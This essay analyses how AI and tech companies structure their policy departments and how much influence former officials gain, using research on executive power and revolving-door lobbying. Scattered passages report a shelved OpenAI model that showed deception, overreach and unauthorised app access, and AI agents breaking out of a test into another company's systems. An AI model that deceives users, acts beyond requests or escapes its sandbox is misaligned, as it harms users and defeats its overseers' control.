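Kent Walker's department at Google covers content policy, government and regulatory affairs, legal matters, risk and compliance, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Kent Walker*. Having one executive in charge of all this makes it easy for Google to be consistent. A company fighting a competition case can't safely give a senator and a judge different accounts, and Walker can settle the wording for both.

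The drawback is that lawyers tend to treat a frank statement about a product's risks as evidence that could be used against the company in court. A policy department run by lawyers may therefore focus on the company's existing disputes and say little about problems that no court or regulator has raised yet. Evidence Action lists competition, content, copyright and privacy as the subjects of Walker's advocacy, and Google has faced legal fights over all four. A reader could test for this bias by comparing the subjects of Google's policy papers with its pending lawsuits, and by looking for AI risks that its researchers discuss but its policy staff do not.

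### Google DeepMind: a lab inside a larger company

DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, has its own policy staff. In June 2026, Owen Larter was its head of frontier policy and public affairs. He discussed how AI companies form their policies in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Larter, 2026).

Some of the lab's policy jobs mainly support its leaders. Google's *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026), a job advertisement from May, asked for ten years' experience in public policy, government affairs or executive engagement. For a similar post, Google DeepMind wanted someone to write briefings and prepare its executives for international events. Walker's department handles lobbying and regulatory affairs for Google as a whole. A minister who meets DeepMind's staff is talking to people close to the models, but Google's position on copyright, for example, comes from elsewhere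 in the company. Larter's title doesn't show whether he reports to the lab's managers or to Walker.

Two changes in the summer of 2026 made DeepMind less separate from the rest of the company. On August 5, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would stop running the lab day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist to work on what Pichai called "actively shaping the future of AGI", meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab and reports to Pichai.

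Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on outside engagements. He will still advise the lab, but he no longer manages the people who build its models. If he assures a prime minister that DeepMind will hold back a risky model, the prime minister should ask whether Kavukcuoglu has agreed. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend.

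In a bigger step reported later that month, Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs as part of a reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

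Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini model teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that people feared the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

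Google has changed its mind before about where to put responsible-AI teams. In 2022 it put RESIN, a team that reviewed the ethics of its AI projects, into the compliance unit of global affairs. Google said this would centralise governance, but some members feared they would end up protecting the company more than consumers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Two years later the company moved other responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. That closeness seems at least as important in 2026, when the models are more capable.

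There is a reasonable case for the latest move, though. At DeepMind, the testers worked under managers who have to release new versions of Gemini on time and could resent a test that delayed one. Walker has no model to launch, and he chairs Google's AI Responsibility Council, according to GASA's *Kent Walker*, so a worrying result may reach senior people faster.

But Walker also has to defend Google against lawsuits and regulators. If the team found that a chatbot was making some users' mental health worse, its report could help people sue the company, so Walker's lawyers would have a reason to limit what the team wrote down. The testers' previous manager had a competing priority too, which was meeting a deadline. Whether the new arrangement is worse depends on whether the testers still see new models early and can still publish what they find. Outsiders can check part of this by comparing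 the test results that Google publishes for Gemini models from before and after September 2026. Shorter or later reports on weapons risks would support the staff's fears.

The move also affects how to interpret a hire. If an official from the Commerce testing centre had joined the responsibility team in July, they would have been working for the executive in charge of lobbying by the end of September, perhaps at the same desk and on the same tests. A biography that still said "Google DeepMind" would not show the change.

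### Meta under Clegg and Kaplan: policy and politics

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, is leaving. On October 20, Allen (2026) reported in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* that he would stay into 2027 to hand over his work. A company spokesperson confirmed the departure to Law360 (*Meta Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*).

Kaplan had been deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, and then George W. Bush's deputy chief of staff for policy, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan*. He joined the company, then called Facebook, in 2011 and built its US policy team from nothing.

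Until January 2025, Joel Kaplan reported to Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister. Facebook had hired Clegg in 2018 to lead its lobbying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Clegg became president for global affairs in 2022 and took over much of the role of Sheryl Sandberg, the departing chief operating officer. Kaplan replaced him as head of both the policy and communications teams, according to Interaksyon's *Meta taps Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025).

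A company that combines policy and communications can react quickly, because the same executive decides what to tell legislators and the press. This structure also suits a company whose problems are largely political. Allen credits Kaplan with guiding Meta's leaders through several changes of party control and helping to build a strong relationship with the incoming Trump administration.

Such a department will tend to neglect subjects that no politician or reporter is asking about, which at an AI company may include how it tests a model before using it internally. It may also drop its promises once the government that wanted them leaves office. A change of position or personnel soon after an election, without new evidence on the subject, is a warning sign. Meta replaced Clegg with Kaplan, a prominent Republican, less than three weeks before Trump's inauguration, while it was trying to repair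 relations with him.

Kaplan's associates, by contrast, described him to Allen as a leading advocate inside Meta for consistency on free expression, even when that was unpopular. People tend to be generous about a departing colleague, but anyone can check this claim by comparing Meta's statements about content rules under President Biden with those under Trump.

### Microsoft, and Meta after Kaplan: policy under a president

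Brad Smith has long been responsible for policy at Microsoft. He became general counsel in 2002, president in 2015 and vice chair in 2021, and reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. He oversees both the company's lawyers and its government affairs staff, as Walker does at Google. Unlike Walker, Smith is also one of his company's most senior general executives and often speaks for it on subjects well outside the law. Microsoft has been influential in Washington under him, although he came from private legal practice and has not held a post in the executive branch or Congress.

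Meta is moving towards a similar structure, but will divide the work between two people. Dina Powell McCormick, its president and vice chairman, is adding external affairs to her duties. She was a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration and earlier served in Bush's White House and State Department. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer since January 2026, will take on policy responsibilities. He previously worked at Microsoft and as a trade official under Trump. This summer he led Meta's settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general over teenagers' safety on social media.

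Allen names two others in the transition. Brian Rice, a former aide to Secretary of State John Kerry, runs US government affairs, and Tucker Bounds, once a spokesman for Senator John McCain, runs communications and public affairs. Allen describes the group as coming from both parties, though three of the four worked for Republicans. It isn't yet clear whether Rice will report to Powell McCormick, who builds data centres, or to Mahoney, who handles lawsuits. A former official considering a job on Rice's team would have reason to ask.

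As president, Powell McCormick can make offers herself. She also co-heads Meta Compute, the company's programme to build AI infrastructure, and Meta is trying to persuade communities that its data centres can benefit them. If a governor asks Meta to contribute more to the local electricity grid, a lobbyist has to consult headquarters, but Powell McCormick helps run the project that would pay for it.

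The weakness is that a president has little time, and her other duties will influence which policy questions she spends it on. She is mostly at Meta's headquarters in California. Permits and power supplies directly affect her infrastructure work, but a proposal for outside testing of AI models doesn't, so it may wait or go to a junior employee. Meta would then take early, detailed positions on energy and construction, and late, brief ones on model safety. This pattern could be harder to see if Mahoney handles some of the questions she doesn't get to, as he may.

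Meta's *Media gallery* lists Powell McCormick, Kaplan and Mahoney alongside the other top executives but doesn't show who they report to, so the table marks their reporting lines as probable.

| Company | In charge of policy | Reports to | Also runs | Past US government posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Kent Walker | Almost certainly Sundar Pichai | Legal, compliance, AI responsibility | Federal prosecutor, adviser to the attorney general |
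| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter, as of June 2026 | Unknown | The lab's public affairs | Not known |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith | Satya Nadella | Legal | None in the executive branch or Congress |
| Meta, until 2027 | Joel Kaplan | Probably Mark Zuckerberg | Communications | White House, budget office |
| Meta, after Kaplan | Dina Powell McCormick | Probably Mark Zuckerberg | AI infrastructure | White House, State Department |
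| Meta, after Kaplan | C.J. Mahoney | Probably Mark Zuckerberg | Legal | Trade official |

### The same bill in three departments

Suppose Congress were considering a bill requiring AI companies to report serious incidents within three days. A department run by lawyers would probably first discuss what a hasty report might admit, and the company would ask for protection from lawsuits. A political department would ask who was sponsoring the bill and how opposing it would look. A president could ask the engineers whether three days was feasible and, if it wasn't, order the changes needed to meet the deadline.

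A former regulator would be useful in all three. The lawyers would want to know how the agency interpreted similar rules, and the political staff would want to know which officials were undecided. The president might want help designing a reporting system the agency would accept. Only this help would directly change how the company handles incidents.

### What is usual in large companies

Other companies also combine law and policy, as Google does. Bloomberg Government described Walker as part of a growing group of general counsels with hybrid roles, but that doesn't establish what share of companies work this way. The best place to look for a percentage is the Public Affairs Council, a US association for public affairs professionals, which surveys companies about how they organise this work.

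Any such percentage depends on whom a company counts as its head of public affairs. Google would report a direct line to the chief executive if it named Walker, but a line to the chief legal officer if it named the person who runs government affairs under him. Anthropic would have to say that its policy head reports to its president, as executives there usually do, and would look in the results like a company that ranks policy lower.

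The number of replies matters too. If 40 percent of 100 randomly chosen companies said that their head of public affairs reported to the chief executive, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, so a rise of five points in the next survey could be chance. Companies with a large, well-established public affairs department may also be more likely to answer.

The policy chiefs at Google, Microsoft and Meta probably all report to the chief executive, while Anthropic's does not and OpenAI's probably does not. Google and Microsoft each have one executive, below the chief executive, who oversees both law and policy. OpenAI probably does too, since Kwon's responsibilities include both. A former official who joins the policy staff at Google, Microsoft or OpenAI should expect the company's lawyers to have a say in the work.

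## Testing whether a policy post carries influence

Two people with the same title at the same company can differ greatly in how often they get their way. Outsiders do not see the meetings that would show this, but they can usually find part of the organisation chart and several other signs of influence, some of which would be hard for a company to fake.

### The case for reading the chart, and the case against

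Reporting lines matter because they affect who gets an executive's time. Suppose a chief executive meets individually with each of eight direct reports for an hour a week. A policy chief who is one of the eight gets about 50 hours a year to argue for, say, delaying a model. One level down, the same person gets none of those hours and has to persuade their manager to use some of the manager's own meeting time to make the argument.

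Information also follows the reporting line. People in the weekly leadership meeting may hear in March about a launch planned for June, while everyone else may not hear until May, when the plan is much harder to change. The manager also has a large say over pay, so someone who raises an awkward objection may be paid less.

A senior title doesn't by itself show that a policy post carries influence. A company can call someone "chief" or "head" to win over a candidate or impress a foreign minister without giving the post any more authority.

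Founders also make decisions in ways an organization chart doesn't show. They have often worked together for years and can agree by phone before the formal meeting starts. Jack Clark's probable share in the founders' controlling vote at Anthropic would not appear on a chart either.

A new team may even be prominent because it is weak. A team that can't change a launch can still publish, and its employer has a reason to advertise it when critics ask what the company is doing about the subject. OpenAI's short-lived mission alignment team had a grand purpose but only seven employees. Dean Ball's team at OpenAI started a public blog within seven weeks of his arrival. That may mean the company values his ideas, or only that a blog was the one thing the team could start without others changing their plans.

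### What researchers have found about power in companies

In 1992 the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein proposed a way to measure the power of individual executives, largely from public records. He distinguished four kinds:

- Structural power comes from formal position. His measures were the share of executives with a higher title, the executive's pay and the number of titles the person held.
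- Ownership power comes from shares held by the executive or the executive's family, and from being a founder or a founder's relative.
- Expert power comes from experience, such as the number of jobs the person has held in the company and whether their background suits its main problems.
- Prestige power comes from standing outside the company, which he measured by seats on other boards, the quality of those boards and an elite education.

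Finkelstein tested these measures on 1,763 top managers in three industries and found strong support for them. *Top Management Team Power in China* proposes a similar measure for listed Chinese companies. It rises with all four of Finkelstein's kinds of power and with three others that are more relevant in Asia, including political connections. Counting political connections is useful for judging how much power former officials have, because their government contacts don't fit neatly into any of the original four kinds.

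By these measures, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, has more structural power than Ball. He also has a great deal of prestige as a former state supreme court justice and head of a think tank. Ball's main asset is expertise. Neither man is a founder.

Prestige is the hardest of the four to interpret, because a company would hire Cuéllar whether it wanted his advice or only wanted a respected person to send to meetings with heads of state.

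One executive rarely holds all the power at the top of an organization. In *Power Relationships Among Top Managers* (2006), researchers asked executives at 51 hospitals about the power relationships in their teams. The chief executive was almost always the most powerful member, but no team had a dominant chief executive and powerless colleagues. This suggests that people other than the founders matter at frontier labs too, though power may be more concentrated there because few hospital chiefs founded the hospital or control its votes.

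While Finkelstein measured people, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, explained why some departments have more say than others by looking at what each does for the rest. In their theory, a department gains power when other departments depend on it to cope with an uncertainty, when nobody else could do so in its place, and when its work is central to theirs.

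The idea came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who suggested that power goes to whoever controls an area of uncertainty. In the tobacco factories he studied, machine breakdowns were the one thing managers could not plan for. Only the maintenance mechanics could fix the machines, and they had far more power than their rank implied.

Hickson's team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories. Hickson recalled in 1989, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, that these were suitable because each had the same easily understood departments. Coping with uncertainty was the best predictor of a department's power.

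Later support was weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used interviews and questionnaires with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. Breweries and universities are also very different from AI labs, so the theory is more useful for suggesting questions than for making predictions.

The theory's most useful distinction is between facing an uncertainty and coping with it. After the blacklisting and the export controls, the US government was one of Anthropic's largest uncertainties. Every policy unit faces that kind of uncertainty, but according to the theory, Cuéllar's unit will gain power only if its work makes the government's next move more predictable or less damaging.

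Other people can also handle the disputes. Engineers have to carry out the security commitments that ended the export controls, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can call officials himself, as can outside lobbying firms. This makes Cuéllar easier to replace, so the theory predicts that he will have to share whatever influence the disputes create.

Ball's position looks even weaker. His team studies how to govern AI that speeds up AI research, which may be OpenAI's largest uncertainty. But the technical staff are the first to know what new models can do, and the Preparedness team tests those models for severe risks. If Ball's team stopped work for a month, it isn't obvious that anyone else at OpenAI would have to stop.

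Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory is still open to an older criticism of such models, that they neglect the power processes inside organisations. One such process is the argument over which uncertainty matters most. At a frontier lab, that could be how a model will behave, what a rival will release next or what a government will order next, and the founders have the largest say in deciding which it is. If they decide it is rivals, the people who understand government become less important, however good they are at their work.

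### Signs of influence and what they cost to fake

These theories suggest seven signs that a policy post carries influence. A sign is strong evidence if a company would lose something by producing it for a post without influence.

The rank of the manager a policy post reports to is the easiest sign of influence to find and among the easiest to fake. A company can change a reporting line on its org chart with almost no effort. The change takes real commitment only if the manager then spends substantial time with the person in the post.

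Staff and budget are somewhat better evidence of influence, because the company has to pay for them. They are most useful for comparing units within one company. Anthropic's communications department has about 80 people, for example, so a policy unit of 15 there would be comparatively small and one of 150 would be large. But a unit may spend a large budget entirely on persuading outsiders, which it can do without any influence over the company itself.

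The right to block or delay a model is much harder to fake, since the person who has it may use it. Written safety rules sometimes name the people who hold this right. Whether any of them has ever used it also matters, because a right that nobody dares to use gives its holder little influence.

Access to unreleased models is risky to grant because every extra person who has it could leak something. An adviser who sees a model's test results two months before the launch decision can affect that decision, but by the evening before, they can only help announce it.

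Securities law penalises false statements in a listed company's filings, so a company has little reason to list a purely decorative post among its executive officers. This test doesn't work for companies that don't publish such filings, and it can identify only the most senior posts.

Signing the company's policy positions or testifying on its behalf is weaker evidence of influence. Testimony carries some weight because lying to Congress is a crime and a company will find it awkward to abandon what its witness promised, but the company may choose a witness for being fluent and likeable. It is more informative when someone other than the policy chief signs a major company position.

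The most convincing sign of influence is that the company gave up something valuable, such as a launch date, a contract or a market, on the unit's advice. Showing this requires evidence of both the loss and the advice. Companies sometimes delay a product for technical reasons and later describe the delay as caution, so a record of the advice from before the decision is much stronger evidence than an executive's recollection.

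### What "reports to the president" means

The first of these signs has to be interpreted differently at each company. Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, which is the highest reporting line an executive can have there, but so do his colleagues. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, works under the chief executive, Sam Altman, so anyone who reports to Brockman is a level below Altman's direct reports.

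Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, runs government affairs, so an employee who reports to him may simply work in the policy department. Kent Walker's title at Google, "president of global affairs", means that he heads a department, not that he is the second most senior person in the company.

Finkelstein's structural measure avoids this confusion because it uses the share of executives who rank higher. A reader can count the executives who rank above the post and those at the same level.

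### The test applied to Ball and Cuéllar

In the table, "shown" means public evidence suggests the sign is present, "absent" means the evidence suggests it is not, and "unknown" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Sign | Costly to fake? | Dean Ball, OpenAI | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's rank relative to peers | No | Shown: reports to the chief strategy officer | Shown: reports to the president, as is usual there |
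| Staff and budget | Partly | Absent: a small team, budget unknown | Unknown: leads all policy work, but numbers are not public |
| Decision rights over releases | Yes | Unknown: none in the published rules, which are older than his team | Unknown: not among his announced duties |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes | Unknown: he expected to work closely with technical staff | Unknown |
| Officer status in filings | Yes | Unknown, but unlikely | Unknown: the "Management" section of Anthropic's filing should settle it |
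| Signs or testifies for the company | Partly | Absent: his first blog post gave only his own views | Absent for the main proposals of November 2026, otherwise unknown |
| Company gave up something valuable on the unit's advice | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Ball and Cuéllar both show the sign of influence that is easiest to fake, but none of those that are hardest to fake. This doesn't prove that they lack influence. By early December 2026, Ball had been at OpenAI for five months and Cuéllar at Anthropic for four, which is very little time to win a difficult argument and have outsiders hear of it.

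Ball's announcement in Hyperdimensional describes a team that works "in close collaboration" with technical staff, lawyers and executives, which does not give the team a veto. But he expected to sit on an internal body, the MAC, whose members he said make some decisions together. If the MAC's minutes showed that it had overruled a product team, the third row of his column would change.

Anthropic announced that Cuéllar would lead its policy work and "help steer" its work with governments. The announcement mentions heads of state, civil society and community groups, but no role for him in deciding when a model is ready. Anthropic's October discount for federal agencies gives up revenue, but companies offer discounts to win customers, and no public evidence connects this one to his advice.

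OpenAI's written rules show more exactly where Ball's team would have to appear to have influence. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties on severe risks in California and the EU. It lists who may propose changes: the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel that reviews risks), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. Global Affairs is not on the list, and neither is Strategic Futures, which did not yet exist.

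The legal department runs the process for updating these rules. Ball has a plausible route to changing them through his manager, Jason Kwon, an executive whose responsibilities include legal work. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. If a later version gives Ball's team the right to propose changes or vote on them, that will be better evidence of influence than anything in his job announcement.

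Access also depends partly on written rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, any employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information. Ball would presumably have had this access from his first day. His access would be a sign of influence only if it went further, for example if he could see the full results before the group made its recommendation.

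### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

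OpenAI gave up something valuable by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The decision is therefore a rare chance to ask whose advice prevailed.

Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't establish that she made it. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision on whether to deploy. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for them. The board can reverse the decision. The framework therefore gave the decision to Altman or someone he designated, who could have been Jain.

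The written rules may not have applied to this case, though. They cover models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI development. Jain complained about deception and overreach, which can disqualify a model even if it reaches none of those thresholds. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, mentioned another control, an alignment test that Astra had to pass before OpenAI used it more widely inside the company. GPT-6.1 may have failed a similar test. Lehane did not say who decides whether a model has passed.

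In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules at the same time. By late September, a different person or group may therefore have held the power to stop a release.

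Still, the public evidence points to safety staff and top management, not a policy unit. Hickson's theory would predict this, because OpenAI's most urgent uncertainty was how the model would behave, and the safety systems team had the tests that could reduce that uncertainty.

Policy staff may have contributed indirectly, because a public promise can make a bad decision more damaging even when the person who made the promise has no vote. On September 9, less than three weeks earlier, Chris Lehane, the head of Global Affairs, had published a promise that OpenAI would slow or stop deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Releasing a deceptive model in October would have made him look foolish to the legislators who had read it.

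Ball's team is responsible for internal governance, so it could have advised on the standard GPT-6.1 had to meet. There is no public evidence that it did. Such evidence would be a memo or meeting record from before September 28, and OpenAI would probably treat either as confidential.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Influence also includes control over what outsiders learn. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the incident, and Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI.

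According to Korbak, OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI told her it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or with the incident, she reported.

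OpenAI also said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Wang's case complicates any explanation based only on METR. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. If her account is right, the three cases may not have the same cause. The former employees also deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, which published an article on the subject on September 1.

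Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Under both, OpenAI had given Korbak the job of talking to the evaluator but kept the power to decide afterwards whether he had done it properly, so being the named contact did not give him control over those exchanges. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing rules on confidential information in the ordinary way, but if Korbak is right, an employee could lose his job, without a written reason, over a conversation that was part of that job.

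A former official who joins a lab to work with government testers or outside evaluators should ask for a written list of what they may share and who can change that list. Ball's unusual freedom would not help here because it covers what he publishes, and he did not mention private conversations with evaluators.

In a letter published on October 8, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI was still working with METR on November 16, when it announced that METR and three other organisations would begin assessments from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, disputes and publication. It is harder for outsiders to check whether auditors see less than before. The best evidence would come from the assessors' reports,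 if they describe what the assessors asked for and did not get.

### Who signs the company's main proposals

Lehane's September statement made a promise and also announced a change of policy. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and synthetic DNA screening. Lehane wrote that the company had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities. He also cited an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution".

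That suggests the research side influenced the policy side. Lehane's unit announced the new position, but the reasons he gave came from the models and from Pachocki.

Ball may have contributed too. One of the four bills, SB 813, would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, similar to the private certification in Ball's 2025 paper. OpenAI endorsed the bill two months after he arrived.

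This is limited evidence of Ball's influence. Lehane did not credit Ball, and he wrote that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require such assessments nationally. The endorsement also committed OpenAI to little, because all four bills had already passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor, too late for OpenAI's support to change their text. A draft from Ball's team dated before Pachocki's essay would make the case for Ball's influence much stronger.

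In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised concrete proposals "soon" for pacing the frontier, which means keeping AI progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. A statement on shared safety standards followed on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman, Brockman and the company signed it. Lehane and Ball did not, although Lehane had signed the September position and the subject is close to that of Ball's first post for his team's blog.

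Anthropic did much the same in November, when Dario Amodei set out a plan for legislation in his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Cuéllar had led Anthropic's policy work for about three months by then. The obvious reading is that Amodei decides the largest questions and Cuéllar's department presents his decisions to governments. Amodei had been asking for enforceable federal safeguards before Cuéllar arrived, so the general direction was not new.

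But a signature shows who backs a proposal, not necessarily who wrote it. Cuéllar's staff could have drafted whole passages, or talked Amodei out of a harsher version. A policy chief also has good reason to want the chief executive's name on a proposal, because legislators pay more attention to it. It is therefore hard to tell from the essay how much Cuéllar contributed, though it is decent evidence that he cannot commit Anthropic to such a plan alone.

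Some of these proposals would burden Anthropic, since a wait of 60 to 90 days is long in an industry that releases models every few weeks. But a law would impose the same wait on Anthropic's rivals, and the company bears no burden unless Congress acts. The burden of shelving GPT-6.1 fell immediately and only on OpenAI, so that decision is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders will sacrifice than either company's proposals are.

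In his memo on the 2028 election, which Politico published in full on November 2, Lehane predicted that AI would be the campaign's main issue and listed five questions for candidates, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, the cost of living, and competition with China. Stanciuc reported that Lehane drew partly on his own polling, in which 66 percent of voters supported continued AI development and 24 percent favoured a pause. Most of those who supported continued development wanted stronger safeguards.

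The memo is good evidence that Lehane has authority over political strategy. He commissions polls, uses the work of OpenAI's analysts and tells politicians bluntly what he thinks will lose them votes, starting with a moratorium on data centres. The memo mostly gives candidates questions to answer, whereas Amodei's essay describes duties that a law would place on his own company. OpenAI would not have to change a training run or a launch date because of Lehane's memo.

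The two documents come from people of different rank, so comparing them reveals little about which company takes policy more seriously. A fairer comparison is between Amodei's essay and the statement that Altman and Brockman signed four weeks after the memo. At both companies, founders put their names to the proposals that would limit what the company may build. A campaign adviser can ask Lehane how OpenAI will respond to a moratorium on data centres, but would need to ask Altman whether the company would accept a legal limit on training.

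## Judging what these moves do to public policy

A former official can gain influence inside a company without changing any law, so judging what a move does to public policy requires looking at government decisions: what rules legislators and agencies wrote, how strictly officials enforced them, and which companies won contracts. People who argue about hiring by AI companies have rarely measured any of these. Economists have measured some of them in lobbying, patents and finance, with mixed results.

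### Three views of the hiring

The Revolving Door Project sees hiring as a tool that helps the AI industry get what it wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts".

On contracts, the Project points to people whose government experience matches what a lab wants to sell. Katrina Mulligan, for example, was a senior Defense Department official working on special operations and now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. The Project thinks former defence officials could give OpenAI an advantage in winning military work, but it doesn't name a contract the company won because it had hired one.

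The Project's clearest example of an effect on rules is AB 1064, a California bill that would have limited children's access to AI chatbots. Two industry groups that OpenAI works with lobbied against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Project attributes the veto to industry opposition. Even if that is right, its account of the veto mentions no former officials, so the case is evidence about the effect of lobbying rather than of hiring people from government.

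Others see the revolving door as normal, because regulators need people who understand the industry and companies need people who understand complicated rules, if only to comply with them cheaply. *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes this argument. It calls close ties between government and business unfortunate but inevitable in a mixed economy. It also calls for more data and fewer anecdotes, which is a fair request of both sides of the debate.

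Dean Ball gave a more personal version of this second view when he said he joined OpenAI because he had to see a lab from inside. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that this was because of his own career path, and that he was not suggesting good AI policy work was impossible outside a lab.

Before he joined OpenAI, Ball used regulatory capture as an argument against giving one government agency control over AI. In his 2025 paper on private governance, he worried less about capture by the labs than by other industries and professions. He wrote that technology companies had rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. But AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, which are some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator would give them all one place to lobby for limits on AI, such as requiring a licensed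 professional to check its work.

Ball argued that elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open. He proposed that competing private certifiers handle technical oversight. *Law Proofing the Future* also treats capture as a reason for restraint, but it favors relying mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and contract law, instead of new rules for AI.

The Revolving Door Project and Ball both fear capture but draw nearly opposite conclusions. The Project wants strong regulation by people without ties to the industry, while Ball wants to avoid creating a powerful office that everyone would try to capture.

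The first two views lead to different predictions. If companies mainly buy favours, we would expect a lobbyist to lose business when a friend in government leaves, and officials to go easy on firms that later hire them. If companies mainly buy expertise, we would expect the lobbyist to keep that business, and officials to do their jobs well to impress future employers.

### Contacts or knowledge?

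Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked in a senator's office fell by 24 percent when the senator left. These lobbyists knew as much about lawmaking as before but had lost a contact in power, so the fall reflects the value of contacts rather than knowledge.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied former congressional staff at US lobbying firms, using half-yearly data from 1998 to 2008. They compared lobbyists whose former bosses had left office with others whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, were still in office. For a typical former staff member, the boss's departure reduced the value of the contracts they worked on by about $182,000 a year. This figure does not measure the lobbyist's pay.

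The timing makes it hard to attribute the drop in revenue to something else. Revenue was not already falling before the senator left. It fell in the next half-year and was still about 20 percent lower three years later.

The drop also depended on how powerful the politician was. It was 36 percent for lobbyists whose senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 percent for those whose senator had sat on the Appropriations Committee, both of which deal with the budget. The researchers found no statistically significant effect for the House of Representatives as a whole, but lobbyists lost 35 percent when their former boss had been on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law.

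The Senate result is based on only 88 lobbyists who lost a contact. It also excludes companies' in-house lobbyists, because nobody reports how much revenue each of them brings in. The researchers warned that former agency staff may depend less on contacts and more on expertise. They found that clients were willing to pay, but had no direct evidence that clients got better laws for their money.

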